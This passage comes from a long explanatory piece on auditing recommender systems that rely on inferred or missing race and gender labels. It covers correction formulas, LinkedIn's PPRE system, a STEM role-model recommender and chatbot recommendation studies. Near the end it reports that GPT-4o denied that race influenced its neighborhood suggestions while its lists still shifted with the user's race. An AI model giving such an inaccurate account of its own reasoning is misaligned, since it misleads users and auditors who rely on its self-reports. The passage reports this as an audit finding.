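| Asian, Hispanic, non-Hispanic Black, non-Hispanic white | 82% | 65.5% |
| Non-Hispanic white and "other" | 88% | 72% |

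The two annotators' 82% agreement only sets an upper limit on their accuracy. When they disagree, at most one of them can be right, so their average accuracy cannot be above 91%. It could be much lower, because both saw the same name and photograph and could make the same mistake.

### What merging categories hides

Behzad and colleagues used only the two broader categories in their race analysis because the four-way labels were unreliable. But merging categories raises agreement even if the labels are no more informative. Suppose 60% of people are white, 20% Asian, 10% Hispanic and 10% Black. Two labelers guessing at random in those proportions would agree 42% of the time with four categories and 52% with two. That ten-point increase is larger than the 6.5-point increase in the audit. The LinkedIn sample may have a different makeup, but the higher agreement is only weak evidence that the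 merged labels are better.

Merging also hides some kinds of underrepresentation. If a recommended list from this example pool is 60% white and 40% Asian, the "other" group has its expected share even though the list has no Black or Hispanic people. The effect on demographic match is worse. A Black user who sees only Asian candidates would have a match rate of 100%, because the audit would label the user and all the candidates "other".

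In one of LinkedIn's own tests, Osoba and colleagues merged the groups differently, comparing Black, Hispanic and Native American members combined with everyone else. Using all six census categories would have meant comparing 15 pairs of groups, many with too little data. Merging the groups gave the test more statistical power, but it put Asian members with white members, whereas the outside audit put them with Black and Hispanic candidates. The two audits could therefore reach different conclusions about race from the same ranking.

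### Estimating race without storing it

LinkedIn designed Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Race/Ethnicity Estimation (PPRE) to measure racial disparities without assigning a race to any member or keeping individual estimates. The system divides the data between two teams in the company. The testing team calculates race probabilities, while the product team holds the recommender's scores and outcomes.

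The testing team first protects the members who reported their race by randomly changing some of their answers. With six categories, the probability of keeping an answer is

e^ε / (e^ε + 5)

where ε controls the strength of the protection, and a lower value gives more privacy. LinkedIn uses 4.5, so about 5% of the answers change. The team combines these records with BISG estimates and reduces probabilities above 0.825. Otherwise, a self-report would stand out because it would give one race a probability of 100%.

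Each team then encrypts its member IDs, and the other team encrypts them a second time. The order makes no difference, so a member has the same doubly encrypted ID in both tables. The testing team uses these IDs to join the tables and then deletes them. The product team's outcomes remain encrypted, but in a form that still allows the testing team to multiply them by race probabilities and add them up. For each race, the result is

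group average = Σ pᵢvᵢ / Σ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that member i belongs to the group and vᵢ is that member's outcome. The product team can decrypt only the totals, and neither team ever sees a member's identity, race probabilities and outcomes together. Members can also opt out.

By 2026, LinkedIn was using PPRE on its live ranking systems. The published tests examined whether the rankings treated candidates fairly and served viewers equally well, but did not measure group representation or demographic match. PPRE excludes members outside the United States and in some states with stricter privacy laws. These exclusions probably explain why, in one test, ranking quality for every racial group was less than 80% of the figure for the full test population. The comparison between groups may still be sound for the members included, but it may not hold for all LinkedIn users.

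Osoba and colleagues warn that, even with privacy protections, someone could identify individuals from aggregate results or reuse the data to discriminate. They also acknowledge that an ε of 4.5 would be weak protection by itself, so the system also depends on encryption, deletion and internal rules. An outside auditor cannot run PPRE and has to trust the company to apply those rules.

Meta has used a similar approach for housing ads. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng et al., 2023) describes a system that estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, groups the estimates into batches and adds random noise to the totals. LinkedIn, by contrast, adds noise to individual self-reports before combining them. Meta also uses its estimates to change which ads people see, so errors can affect the service as well as the audit.

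### The dispute over inferring gender

Some critics oppose inferring gender even when the label is correct, mainly because they believe people have the right to define their own gender and a system that assigns one takes that decision away. A wrong label can also cause distress, especially for transgender people. Inferring gender from names or faces reinforces the belief that gender is visible from outside, and using only the labels "woman" and "man" excludes non-binary people.

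*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) raises ethical and scientific objections to inferring demographic traits from names. Three of its authors are trans and have names that common tools would probably fail to interpret. According to Dong and Wang, the paper describes inferring real people's gender from their names as unacceptable. It also argues that such research confuses different aspects of gender, and that testing a tool against self-reports from one population may not show how well it works in another.

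Dong and Wang accept the ethical case and call all gender prediction illegitimate because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. But they argue that predictions used only to describe patterns across a group, which they call "imputation", can still be valid when the discrimination depends on how others perceive a person's gender. For example, a non-binary person whom others perceive as a woman may experience the same street harassment as a woman. Similarly, if recruiters overlook candidates with women's names, an auditor can detect that without knowing each candidate's gender identity.

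Dong and Wang distinguish sexism that favors men and masculinity from sexism that targets people who do not conform to gender norms. Imputed labels can help measure the first, but a method that assumes everyone is a woman or a man will miss much of the second. They therefore recommend imputation only when it brings a benefit auditors cannot reasonably get another way. They also recommend defining gender narrowly, as in "perceived gender based on a written name", and reporting only group results calculated from probabilities.

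Without imputation, discrimination may go undetected. In 2013, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used imputed race to find disparities in car loans, and companies and politicians who wanted to limit the bureau's powers attacked the statistics as invalid. Rejecting all imputation could make such evidence easier to dismiss. But even if imputation is acceptable in principle, a particular tool may not work. The high error rate for Chinese women means that even a carefully defined group measurement can be wrong if the tool does not suit the people in the audit.

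Imputing labels is easier to justify for measuring group representation than for measuring demographic match. An outside auditor usually cannot ask thousands of recommended people for their gender, and recruiters' perceptions of those people may be what matters. A platform that wants to know whether users see people like themselves can ask users how they identify. It has to ask non-binary users, because a tool that labels them as women or men will record false matches.

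## Correcting for missing and wrong labels

A match rate depends on two labels, the user's and the recommended person's, and either may be missing or wrong. An auditor can sometimes calculate how much this distorts the result, but only by making assumptions about who lacks a label and why the errors occur.

### What missing labels do to a match rate

Suppose each user of a mentoring site receives one recommended mentor, the site has a race label for every mentor but only 46% of users, and 80% of the labeled users have a mentor of their own race. Confirmed matches then make up 0.46 × 0.80 = 36.8% of all users. The other 54% could all be mismatches or all be matches, so the true match rate lies between 36.8% and 90.8%. In general,

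cm ≤ true match rate ≤ cm + (1 − c)

where c is the share of users with a label and m is the match rate among them. The table compares four ways of handling the unlabeled users.

| Treatment | Reported match rate | Assumption about unlabeled users |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 80% | They match as often as labeled users |
| Count them as failures | 36.8% | None of them match |
| Impute a 50% match rate | 63.8% | The model behind the 50% is right |
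| Report bounds | 36.8% to 90.8% | None |

Dropping unlabeled users is safe only if they resemble labeled users. LinkedIn's data suggest that they may not, since senior members seem more likely to report their race. Counting unlabeled users as failed matches confuses the quality of the recommendations with the completeness of the records. If the site matches 80% of students at each of two colleges, but has labels for 30% of students at one and 60% at the other, the colleges will appear to have match rates of 24% and 48%. The same question arises for students without a race label in the role-model study, which is covered later among the education audits.

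Imputation fills in missing labels using other information, such as names or the match rates of similar users, and can give the best single estimate if the model is good. However, the auditor should not treat imputed labels as self-reported, because that would make the result look more certain than it is.

An auditor can narrow these wide bounds by raising the response rate, but not by surveying more users at the same rate. Adding a modest assumption also narrows them. If unlabeled users match at a rate within 15 percentage points of the labeled users' rate, the overall rate is between 71.9% and 88.1%. Alternatively, the auditor can work out what would overturn a conclusion. For example, the claim that the site matches at least 70% of users is false if it matches fewer than 61.5% of the unlabeled ones.

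Missing labels on both sides make the problem worse. If the site also lacks labels for 30% of the mentors, and these gaps are unrelated to those on the other side, only 32.2% of pairs have both labels. If 80% of those pairs match, the true match rate across all pairs is between 25.8% and 93.6%.

### Reversing random errors

Now suppose that everyone has a label, the attribute has two values, and 10% of the labels are wrong for users and for recommended people alike. If the errors are independent of each other and of whether the pair truly matches, a wrong label on one side turns a match into a mismatch or a mismatch into a match. Wrong labels on both sides cancel out. With error rates a for users and b for recommended people, the probability that exactly one label is wrong is

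h = a + b − 2ab

and a true match rate t appears as

m = t(1 − h) + (1 − t)h

Here h is 0.18, so a true rate of 80% appears as 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 = 69.2%. Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (m − h) / (1 − 2h)

Putting 0.692 into this formula returns 0.80. Random errors pull the match rate toward 50%, so they can also exaggerate matching. For example, users from a small group with a true match rate of 20% would appear to have a rate of 30.8%.

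The correction is sensitive to the assumed error rate. If the auditor observes a rate of 69.2%, the corrected rate is 73.7% assuming 5% errors on each side and 89.2% assuming 15%. Dividing by 1 − 2h also magnifies sampling error, so a margin of error of three points becomes 4.7 points when the error rates are 10%. A corrected rate below zero or well above 100% suggests that the assumptions are wrong.

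Real tools make more errors for some groups than for others, and the auditor then needs separate rates. In the earlier list of 50 Chinese women and 50 Chinese men, Genderize.io's error rates of 43% and 13% made women's share look like 35%. The correction for group representation is

true share of women = (observed share − 0.13) / (1 − 0.43 − 0.13)

which gives 0.22 / 0.44 = 50%. If the users are women who have reported their own gender, this is also their match rate.

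For several races and errors on both sides, the same idea requires matrices. Let T be the table of true pairs, with a row for each race of user and a column for each race of recommended person, and let O be the table of labeled pairs. Then

O = A T Bᵀ, so T = A⁻¹ O (Bᵀ)⁻¹

where each column of A shows how the tool labels users of one true race, and B does the same for recommended people. The corrected match rate is the sum of the diagonal of T. If the tool barely distinguishes two groups, the inverse becomes unstable and small sampling errors produce large changes in the answer.

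### False matches from shared clues

These formulas fail when both people's labels are inferred from the same clue. Suppose a recommender often introduces people who have the same surname, and 60% of people with that surname are white and 40% are Black. A tool that assigns the most likely race labels all of them white, so every pair appears to match. If race does not otherwise affect who is introduced to whom, the true match rate is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. The correction for independent errors would give a match rate of 1,300%, which is impossible.

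Location can have a similar effect, because many recommenders favor people who live nearby, and BISG uses place of residence to estimate race. Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG, the version that adds first names, on about 1.85 million North Carolina voters in 100 ZIP codes. Where a ZIP code had 100 more Black voters than the statewide share would predict, the tool's count of Black voters shifted upward by about 22 relative to the true count. The corresponding shift for white voters was 18. (The paper's formula defines the error with the opposite sign, but its totals fit only this reading.) A tool that favors the locally common race will tend to give neighbors the same label, so an auditor could mistake a preference for nearby people for matching by race.

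One remedy is to use different sources for the two sides, such as self-reports for users and names for recommended people. Another is to check a sample of pairs rather than individuals. If s is the share of true matches that the tool labels as matches, and f is the share of true mismatches that it labels as matches, then

t = (m − f) / (s − f)

This works even if the errors are correlated, as long as the checked pairs are typical of the rest. In the surname example, s and f are both 1, so the formula divides by zero. The labels in that example contain no information about matching, so no correction can recover it.

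### Assigning the likeliest group or using probabilities

The Florida test described earlier compared two methods, thresholding and weighting. Thresholding assigns each person to one group, often only if the probability for that group exceeds a threshold. Weighting counts each person partly toward every group. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains when each method overstates or understates a gap in outcomes between groups. Its examples use loan approval as the outcome, but the outcome could equally be reaching the top 25 of a candidate search.

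They imagine two neighborhoods of 100 people. Group A makes up 70% of the high-income neighborhood and 30% of the low-income one, and everyone else belongs to group B. Thresholding labels everyone in the high-income neighborhood as A and everyone in the low-income one as B. The first two rows of the table use their paper's lending policies, and the last two vary the approval rates.

| Approval rates | True gap, A minus B | Thresholding | Weighting |
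|---|---|---|---|
| 100% in the high-income area, 0% in the low-income area | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
| High-income: A 70%, B 80%. Low-income: A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| High-income: A 80%, B 70%. Low-income: A 30%, B 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |
| Both areas: A 80%, B 60% | 20 | 8 | 3 |

Thresholding compares the two neighborhoods instead of the two groups. It overstates the gap between groups when outcomes differ greatly between neighborhoods, as in the first three rows, and understates it when outcomes differ only between neighbors of different groups, as in the last row.

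Weighting has a single source of bias. For group A,

weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(A, Y | Z)] / P(A)

where Y is the outcome, Z is the information used to predict the group, and the covariance measures whether members of A do better than other people with the same Z. If they do not, as in the first row, weighting is accurate. If A is favored among otherwise similar people, weighting understates the gap, and if B is favored, weighting overstates it. An auditor looking for discrimination usually fears that the system favors the advantaged group among similar people, which is where weighting makes the problem look smaller.

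Chen and colleagues found the pattern in the third row in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They had applicants' self-reported race and compared it with predictions based only on location. Thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 overstated the gaps further and left 63% of applicants unclassified. The lower threshold did better only because two opposing errors partly canceled out, so it may not do better elsewhere.

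Thresholding can also make results look too precise. In the main simulation of *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026), replacing probabilities with the most likely group produced confidence intervals that were 39% narrower than the correct ones and contained the true value only 1% of the time. Thresholding can also distort simple counts. Kurbucz cites research that attributed 11.9 points of a 28.2-point undercount of African American voters in a commercial file to labeling people by their most likely group. Weighting is therefore the better default for measuring group representation, though it doesn't fully solve the problem.

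For demographic match, the expected-match formula in the previous section is a form of weighting. It understates matching if the recommender pairs people by race more closely than their names and locations would predict. For example, if a user and a mentor each have a 60% chance of being Black and a 40% chance of being white, the formula gives a 52% chance of a match. If the system always matched by race, the true figure would be 100%, and an audit using the formula would miss much of the matching it is meant to detect.

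*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) offers a correction called BIRDiE, which compares people who live in the same area but have different surnames. If people whose surnames are more common among Black Americans have different outcomes, and surnames themselves have no effect, the difference must reflect race. In North Carolina, the share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher than the share of white voters. The usual BISG-based method estimated this gap at 24.1 points, and BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5. But systems that recommend people usually display their names. If users react to those names, surnames affect clicks and the method's main assumption fails, so BIRDiE is suited to outcomes determined before anyone sees a name.

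### How proxy race changed a regression

Auditors often use regression to compare groups while adjusting for other differences. Xin and colleagues tested how regression results change when race is inferred with BIFSG. They assigned each North Carolina voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code, then compared the results for self-reported and inferred race. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters, before any adjustment.

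| Group | Reported race | Effect of mixing groups alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |

The middle column shows the effect of mislabeling alone. Of the voters the tool labeled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white, which lowers the group's average extra premium from $2.66 to about $2.08. Many of the voters labeled white were not white, which raises that group's average by about $0.37. The gap between the two labeled groups is therefore $1.71, about a third less than the true gap.

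Yet the actual regression on inferred race exaggerated the Black-white gap, because the tool's errors were related to premiums. Premiums depend on ZIP code, and so does the tool's chance of labeling someone Black. Adjusting for age and gender did little to correct this, leaving a gap of $3.26 with inferred race and $2.55 with reported race. After also adjusting for local income, poverty and unemployment, the gaps were $2.27 and $1.74.

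The study did not examine a recommender, but the problem can arise wherever location affects both the label and the outcome. If a candidate search favors certain districts, an auditor cannot assume that errors in inferred race will only shrink the gap.

### Bounds from combining two datasets

When an auditor doesn't know people's race, they typically combine two datasets. One links names or locations to outcomes, and the other, such as the census, links names or locations to race. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) show in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that the two datasets together usually cannot determine the gap between groups, even with unlimited data.

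The reason is visible in a two-by-two table. For any given location, the auditor knows the totals for each race and each outcome but not the four cells inside. The share of people who both belong to group A and have the favorable outcome must satisfy

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share ≤ min(p, q)

where p is the share in group A and q is the share with the favorable outcome. Adding up the lowest and highest possible values over all locations gives bounds on the gap.

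In the second row of the lending table, 73% of the high-income neighborhood and 27% of the low-income neighborhood receive loans. The share of residents who both belong to A and receive a loan is between 43% and 70% in the high-income neighborhood, and between 0% and 27% in the low-income one. Each group has 100 members, so A's approval rate is between 43% and 97%. B receives the rest of the 100 approvals, so the gap is between −14 and +94 points. This range includes the true gap of 10 points, but also both estimates and zero.

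The bounds narrow when location or surname predicts race or the outcome well. In the first row of the table, location fully determines approval, and the bounds shrink to the correct value of 40. Kallus and colleagues used county, income or both to predict race in mortgage data, and obtained wide ranges that all included both the true gap and zero. In their other case, on doses of the drug warfarin, very informative genetic predictors of race gave much tighter bounds.

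The same inequality applies to a pair of people. For the user and mentor who each have a 60% probability of being Black, the chance of a match could be as low as 20% or as high as 100%, depending on how the recommender pairs people. The 52% estimate assumes that it pairs them without regard to race. When the bounds are wide, the auditor cannot draw a firm conclusion from the evidence, and collecting some real labels would be more useful than refining the model.

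### Correcting an audit that sees only totals

Outside auditors often get even less information. A social media platform may tell an advertiser how many people saw an ad without identifying them, which rules out methods that need each person's probability. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) develops a correction for this situation. Its audit measures group representation among the people who see an ad, rather than matching between users and recommended people.

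The auditor runs two ads at the same time, aimed at the same audience, which has equal numbers of people labeled Black and white. One ad is neutral, and the auditor suspects the platform will show the other to fewer Black users. The auditor measures skew as the difference between the two ads in the share of recipients who are Black.

Imana and colleagues estimated the label errors by applying BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters. At a probability threshold of 0.5, about 47% of the people labeled Black were white, and about 14% of those labeled white were Black. If the platform showed the suspect ad to 8.7% of Black users and 11.3% of white users, and the neutral ad to 10% of both, the measured skew would be 6.5 points with correct labels. With these errors, it would be about 2.2 points, assuming the few people of other races receive ads at the same rate as white users.

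They prove that, under their assumptions, inferred labels always understate existing skew and do not create skew where there is none. The main assumption is that the platform's algorithm responds to users' true race and not to the clues that BISG uses. The result does not apply to every setting, since the insurance study shows that labeling errors can exaggerate a gap when they are related to the outcome.

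The auditor corrects the result by using the known error rates and the reported totals to solve two equations, one for the overall delivery rate and one for the skew. From the solutions, the auditor estimates how many recipients in each labeled group belong to the other, moves that many between the groups, and repeats the significance test.

In simulations with an audience of 10,000 (about 650 views per ad), the uncorrected audit missed skew when Black users saw the ad at 74% to 92% of the neutral rate and the rate for white users rose by the same amount. At 74%, white users were 1.7 times as likely as Black users to see the ad. The corrected audit detected skew throughout this range. Larger audiences and higher BISG thresholds reduced the range of skew that the uncorrected audit missed. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cut the share of white people among those labeled Black from 47%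 to 38%, but it also excludes people whose names are less distinctive.

Imana and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations used expected error rates, without random variation. A correction magnifies noise as well as skew, and their significance test does not account for the added noise, so some of the extra detections could be false alarms on a real platform.

### When re-ranking relies on inferred labels

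Errors that roughly cancel out in a total can still harm individuals if a system uses the labels to move people up or down. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) tested this with a LinkedIn re-ranking algorithm that requires each group to hold roughly its share of the places at every point in the list. The researchers used rankings of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrians. These people had stated their gender, and online workers had labeled their race from photographs. The researchers re-ranked each list with these reference labels and then with labels inferred from names or faces, and measured group representation and exposure.

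With the reference labels, the algorithm brought every group close to its expected share. With inferred labels, the results were usually less fair. One combination of name-based tools made the chess list less fair than it had been before re-ranking. That combination labeled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic men, and labeled three Hispanic men as white. The men wrongly labeled as Hispanic took places meant for Hispanic men, whose representation fell below its original level.

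In the list of founders, one tool mislabeled three high-scoring Black men as white or Asian. The algorithm therefore counted too few Black men near the top and moved two low-scoring Black men to very high positions, which left the group overrepresented. A standard measure of ranking quality barely changed in any of the three lists, so a company monitoring only that measure would miss these faults.

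Many of the affected groups were very small, so a few errors had large effects. The study also assigned each person a single label. An algorithm that used probabilities might do better on average, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that any particular list could still be unfair, which matters more in hiring than in online dating. They advise against re-ranking on inferred labels unless the labels are extremely accurate. Dong and Wang defend imputation for describing groups, so their argument does not cover re-ranking, which relies on guesses about individuals.

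### A reporting checklist

An audit that uses incomplete or inferred labels should report the following:

- Coverage: the share of users, of recommended people and of pairs with the necessary labels. The race of unlabeled people is unknown, so the auditor can compare coverage across features that are known, such as college or seniority, and use outside figures to estimate coverage by race.
- A validation sample with self-reported labels where possible. A random sample of 400 people from a pool that is 4% Black women would contain about 16 of them, too few to estimate an error rate. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), on audits of labels made by AI, recommends dividing the data into parts and sampling from each, because a simple random sample contains almost no cases that the AI missed. It also recommends hiding the outcome from the people who check the labels, since seeing it changes their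 judgments. For a match rate, the sample should consist of pairs.
- An error matrix for each side, showing counts. "Accuracy" can be ambiguous: in the North Carolina data, 73.9% of the voters labeled Black were Black, but the tool found only 64.7% of the Black voters. The matrix should include non-binary people even if the tool has no such label, since no formula can recover a group that the tool never assigns.
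- Bounds for missing labels, and for inferred ones where the data permit, alongside the best single estimate. Confidence intervals should be separate, because they measure sampling error and will shrink in a larger sample even if the labels are poor.
- Results from at least one other label source and, if the audit uses thresholds, from several of them. The auditor should also state how large the label errors would have to be to reverse the conclusion.

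## Auditing recommendations in education

*Using Social Media to Promote STEM Education* (He, Murphy and Luo, 2016) describes an early education recommender that deliberately matched people by gender and race, which most recommenders do only as a side effect. It recommended LinkedIn members with careers in science and technology to college students found on Twitter. A recommendation counted as correct only if the two people shared a gender and a race. Later audits in education mostly examine chatbots that suggest universities, courses or scholars. They usually measure group representation, or whether the answer changes with the user's identity, rather than demographic match.

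### How the role-model recommender worked

He and colleagues wanted to draw more students into STEM. They cited psychological research in which students preferred role models of their own gender and race, though that preference does not establish that matched role models help students more.

To find students, the researchers collected followers of 112 US college accounts on Twitter. They searched tweets and profiles for phrases such as "#finalsweek", checked the results by hand, and identified 1,103 students and 1,310 other users. A classifier trained on these people's use of emojis, hashtags and expressions like "LOL" then picked out another 18,351 likely students. The classifier was right 84% of the time in testing, so the final group of 19,454 probably included many people who were not in college.

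The researchers found role models by searching LinkedIn for common American first names and for surnames common among Asian, Black and Hispanic people. They kept 25,637 people in the United States who worked in STEM, or who had a STEM degree and worked in a related industry such as finance. Searching by surname made the pool more diverse, so its racial makeup cannot serve as a benchmark for the STEM workforce.

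The researchers inferred gender and race from names and profile photographs. They used three tools and kept the answer with the highest confidence score.

| Label | Students | Role models |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 80% | 97% |
| Race | 46% | 92% |

Coverage was lower for students because some Twitter users use invented names or photographs of objects. As a result, the system could compare race in fewer than half of all possible pairs. "Asian" and "Asian Pacific Islander" were also separate race labels, so two people of the same background could count as a mismatch if the tools labeled them differently.

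The system scored every role model on four similarities to the student and ranked them by the average:

score = (gender + race + location + interests) / 4

Gender and race each score 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The location score compares the spelling of two place names. The interest score compares the student's hashtags with the role model's listed skills and interests, and divides the number they share by the number of distinct entries across both lists. If an attribute is missing, the system leaves it out and averages the rest.

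This treatment of missing attributes affects the ranking. Suppose three role models share a student's gender and city, and each has an interest score of 0.05.

| Role model's race label | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the student's | (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.05) / 4 | 0.76 |
| Missing | (1 + 1 + 0.05) / 3 | 0.68 |
| Different from the student's | (1 + 0 + 1 + 0.05) / 4 | 0.51 |

The role model without a race label does almost as well as one whose label matches the student's. If the student has no race label, every comparison leaves out race, so the ranking cannot take racial matches into account.

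An interest score of 0.05 is realistic. If a student has 20 hashtags, a role model has 20 skills, and they share two, the score is 2/38. That adds about 0.01 to the average, while a shared gender adds 0.25, so interests do little more than break ties. He and colleagues noticed that students of the same background received role models from various industries and took this as a sign that interests contributed, but differences in the students' locations could have produced the same variety.

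### What "matching accuracy" counts

He and colleagues tested the system on 2,000 students from the 297 US cities with at least 100,000 people. They read the profiles of each student and of the student's top five role models. A role model counted as correct if they really worked in STEM and had the same gender, race and location as the student. The researchers then calculated

matching accuracy = students with at least n correct role models out of five / all students

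The table shows the results when n is 1.

| Students from | Same city required | Same state required |
|---|---|---|
| All 297 cities | 42% | about 47% |
| The ten cities with the most role models | 57% | 57% |

He et al. give the 47% figure only as a 13% improvement, which fits their other figures if the 13% is a relative increase. Students in the ten cities, which include San Francisco, New York and Atlanta, had more local role models to choose from.

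One of the paper's examples is an Asian woman from Round Rock, Texas, who received these five role models:

| Role model | Location | Occupation | Correct at state level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian woman | Lubbock | Enrollment specialist at a college | No, not in STEM |
| Black woman | Houston | Design consultant | No, different race |
| Asian woman | Houston | Registered nurse | Yes |
| Asian woman | Houston | Director in nursing | Yes |
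| White woman | Houston | Business development manager | No, different race |

All five role models match the student on gender and three match her on race, so her gender match rate is 100% and her race and joint match rates are both 60%. With n set to 1, the list succeeds at state level, where two role models count as correct, and fails at city level, where none do. Round Rock is next to Austin, but a system that compares the spelling of city names cannot take that into account.

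### Why high accuracy would not mean good recommendations

The ranking skips missing attributes, but the evaluation counts them as failures. When the researchers could not determine a student's gender, race or location, they recorded no correct role models for that student. They do not report how often this happened. If they could assess 80% of the students, the system found a match for 53% of those. If they could assess only half, it found one for 84% of those. Reporting bounds for missing labels would have shown this uncertainty.

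The test also evaluates the system on attributes it was designed to match. Gender, race and location make up three-quarters of the ranking score and three of the four conditions for a correct match. A high result would show that the labels were mostly right and that the pool contained suitable people, but not that the student shared any interests with the role models. He and colleagues did not check for shared interests because students rarely state their interests explicitly.

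Without a chance baseline, it is hard to say whether 42% is high or low. If a share p of the STEM professionals in a student's city match the student on gender and race, the probability that five people drawn at random from that city include at least one match is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

When p is 10%, this is 41%, almost the same as the result for all 297 cities. When p is 30%, it is 83%. These figures assume that the draw is limited to the right city, which the real system had to infer from spelling. A fair comparison would also calculate matching accuracy for lists of five random professionals from each student's city.

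In the paper's other example, a white man in Atlanta is shown five white men from the Atlanta area, two of whom work for the same messaging-app company, Yik Yak. All five count as correct matches, so his list gets the highest possible matching accuracy, the same as a perfect list for a Black woman. Yet his list includes no women or people of color, and white men are the students least likely to lack role models of their own group in STEM.

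The paper does not break the results down by gender or race, so the average may hide large differences between groups. If 60% of the students were white, and 55% of white students but only 22.5% of the others had a match, overall accuracy would still be 42%.

The study did not measure any effect on students either. The researchers tweeted each student a link to a page showing the five role models and a survey, but very few replied. A third of those who answered agreed that the recommendations were good, and a third said that having role models in STEM would make them more interested in the field. He et al. argue that measuring the real impact could mean following students for more than ten years. But they could have run a shorter experiment by giving a random half of the students unmatched role models and comparing how many in each group opened a profile or contacted someone.

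### Consent

He and colleagues do not mention asking for consent or obtaining an ethics review. They call their method non-intrusive because students could ignore the tweet and role models could decline to connect. But people could make these choices only after the researchers had collected their profiles, analyzed their names and faces, and assigned them a gender and race. The role models had posted their profiles for professional purposes and had not volunteered to advise students.

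The researchers also argue that recommending STEM careers to someone who is not a student does no harm. They do not consider the effect of a wrong demographic label. If a stranger guessed a transgender student's gender incorrectly from a photograph, the student might receive five role models chosen to match the wrong gender.

He and colleagues propose a future version in which students would log in with their Twitter accounts. Students who chose to join could state their gender and race, which would fill many of the gaps in the labels, and say whether they wanted a match. Role models would need a separate invitation.

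### Universities and neighborhoods for users of different races

Chatbots can recommend people, places or courses without a profile, using whatever the user reveals in conversation. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, asked seven models to suggest five US universities, or five neighborhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. They used government statistics to calculate

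mean share = average, across the recommended places, of (people of the user's race there / all people there)

If a Black student is recommended four universities that are each 5% Black and one that is 80% Black, the mean share is 20%. Five universities that are each 20% Black would give the same result, although studying at them might be a very different experience. Unlike a match rate, which describes the recommended people, mean share describes the people the user would live or study among.

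The researchers wrote prompts from imaginary users, such as a high school senior with certain grades and a preference about cost. Some users stated their race at the end ("Keep in mind that I am Black"). Others implied it through dialect or by mentioning an activity, such as a sport or club, that the model associated with a race. Each model received 8,600 prompts per task. The table shows the mean shares for GPT-4o.

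| Task and user | No signal | Dialect | Associated activity | Stated race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, Black user | 9.4% | 9.5% | 14.0% | 27.6% |
| Universities, Hispanic user | 13.0% | 14.1% | 14.5% | 35.1% |
| Universities, Asian user | 3.9% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 7.9% |
| Universities, white user | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Neighborhoods, Black user | 12.5% | 12.5% | 19.7% | 34.1% |
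| Neighborhoods, Hispanic user | 35.2% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 47.1% |
| Neighborhoods, Asian user | 10.6% | 10.4% | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| Neighborhoods, white user | 39.2% | 38.1% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

The other models were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet. In all seven models, stating that the user was Black raised the mean Black share for universities to between 2.6 and 3.9 times its level with no signal of race. Implying the user's race had less consistent effects. Mentioning associated activities raised the Black share of the neighborhoods Gemini recommended from 11.3% to 30.8%, but left the share for GPT-4o Mini's universities almost unchanged. Dialect usually made little difference.

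The tests of implied race may exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. The researchers chose the activities by asking each model what it most "stereotypically associated" with each group, so these cues were the most likely to produce an effect. Some activities could also be a good reason to recommend a different neighborhood, whatever the user's race.

Even users who state their race may not want a higher mean share. A Black student who asks a chatbot to keep their race in mind may want many Black classmates, but could also want scholarships or a university where Black students do well. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that models should use identity when the user asks for it and disclose that they have done so. They are more concerned about implied race, because the user may not know that the model has inferred it. In neighborhood recommendations, such inferences could repeat the history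 of steering minority residents to particular areas.

White users received similar lists whether or not they stated their race. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the models' default recommendations suit white users best, and that other users have to reveal more to get the same service. The mean share only partly supports this, because there is no benchmark for the share of white students at the universities open to each student. GPT-4o's four shares for universities recommended with no signal add up to 104%, so the categories must overlap, probably because Hispanic people can be of any race. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing prompts than for describing who attends the universities.

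A high mean share can also come from recommending the same few places repeatedly. When users said they were Black, the neighborhoods Llama 3.1 70B recommended had a mean share of 50.4%, but together they contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents. Gemini's had a lower mean share, 44.6%, but contained more than half of those residents. An auditor should report this coverage along with the mean share.

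Comparing lists can reveal an influence of race that a chatbot denies, so asking it about its reasons is not enough. The researchers followed each recommendation with the question "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When GPT-4o answered "no" to users whose prompts had stated or implied that they were Black, the neighborhoods it recommended were still 15.9% Black on average, compared with 12.5% for users whose prompts gave no indication of race.

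### Universities and courses for users of different genders

Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, tested three small models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They created 360 profiles by combining three genders, three economic classes and 40 nationalities, and asked the models to recommend three master's programs for each. Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were in the United States or the United Kingdom.

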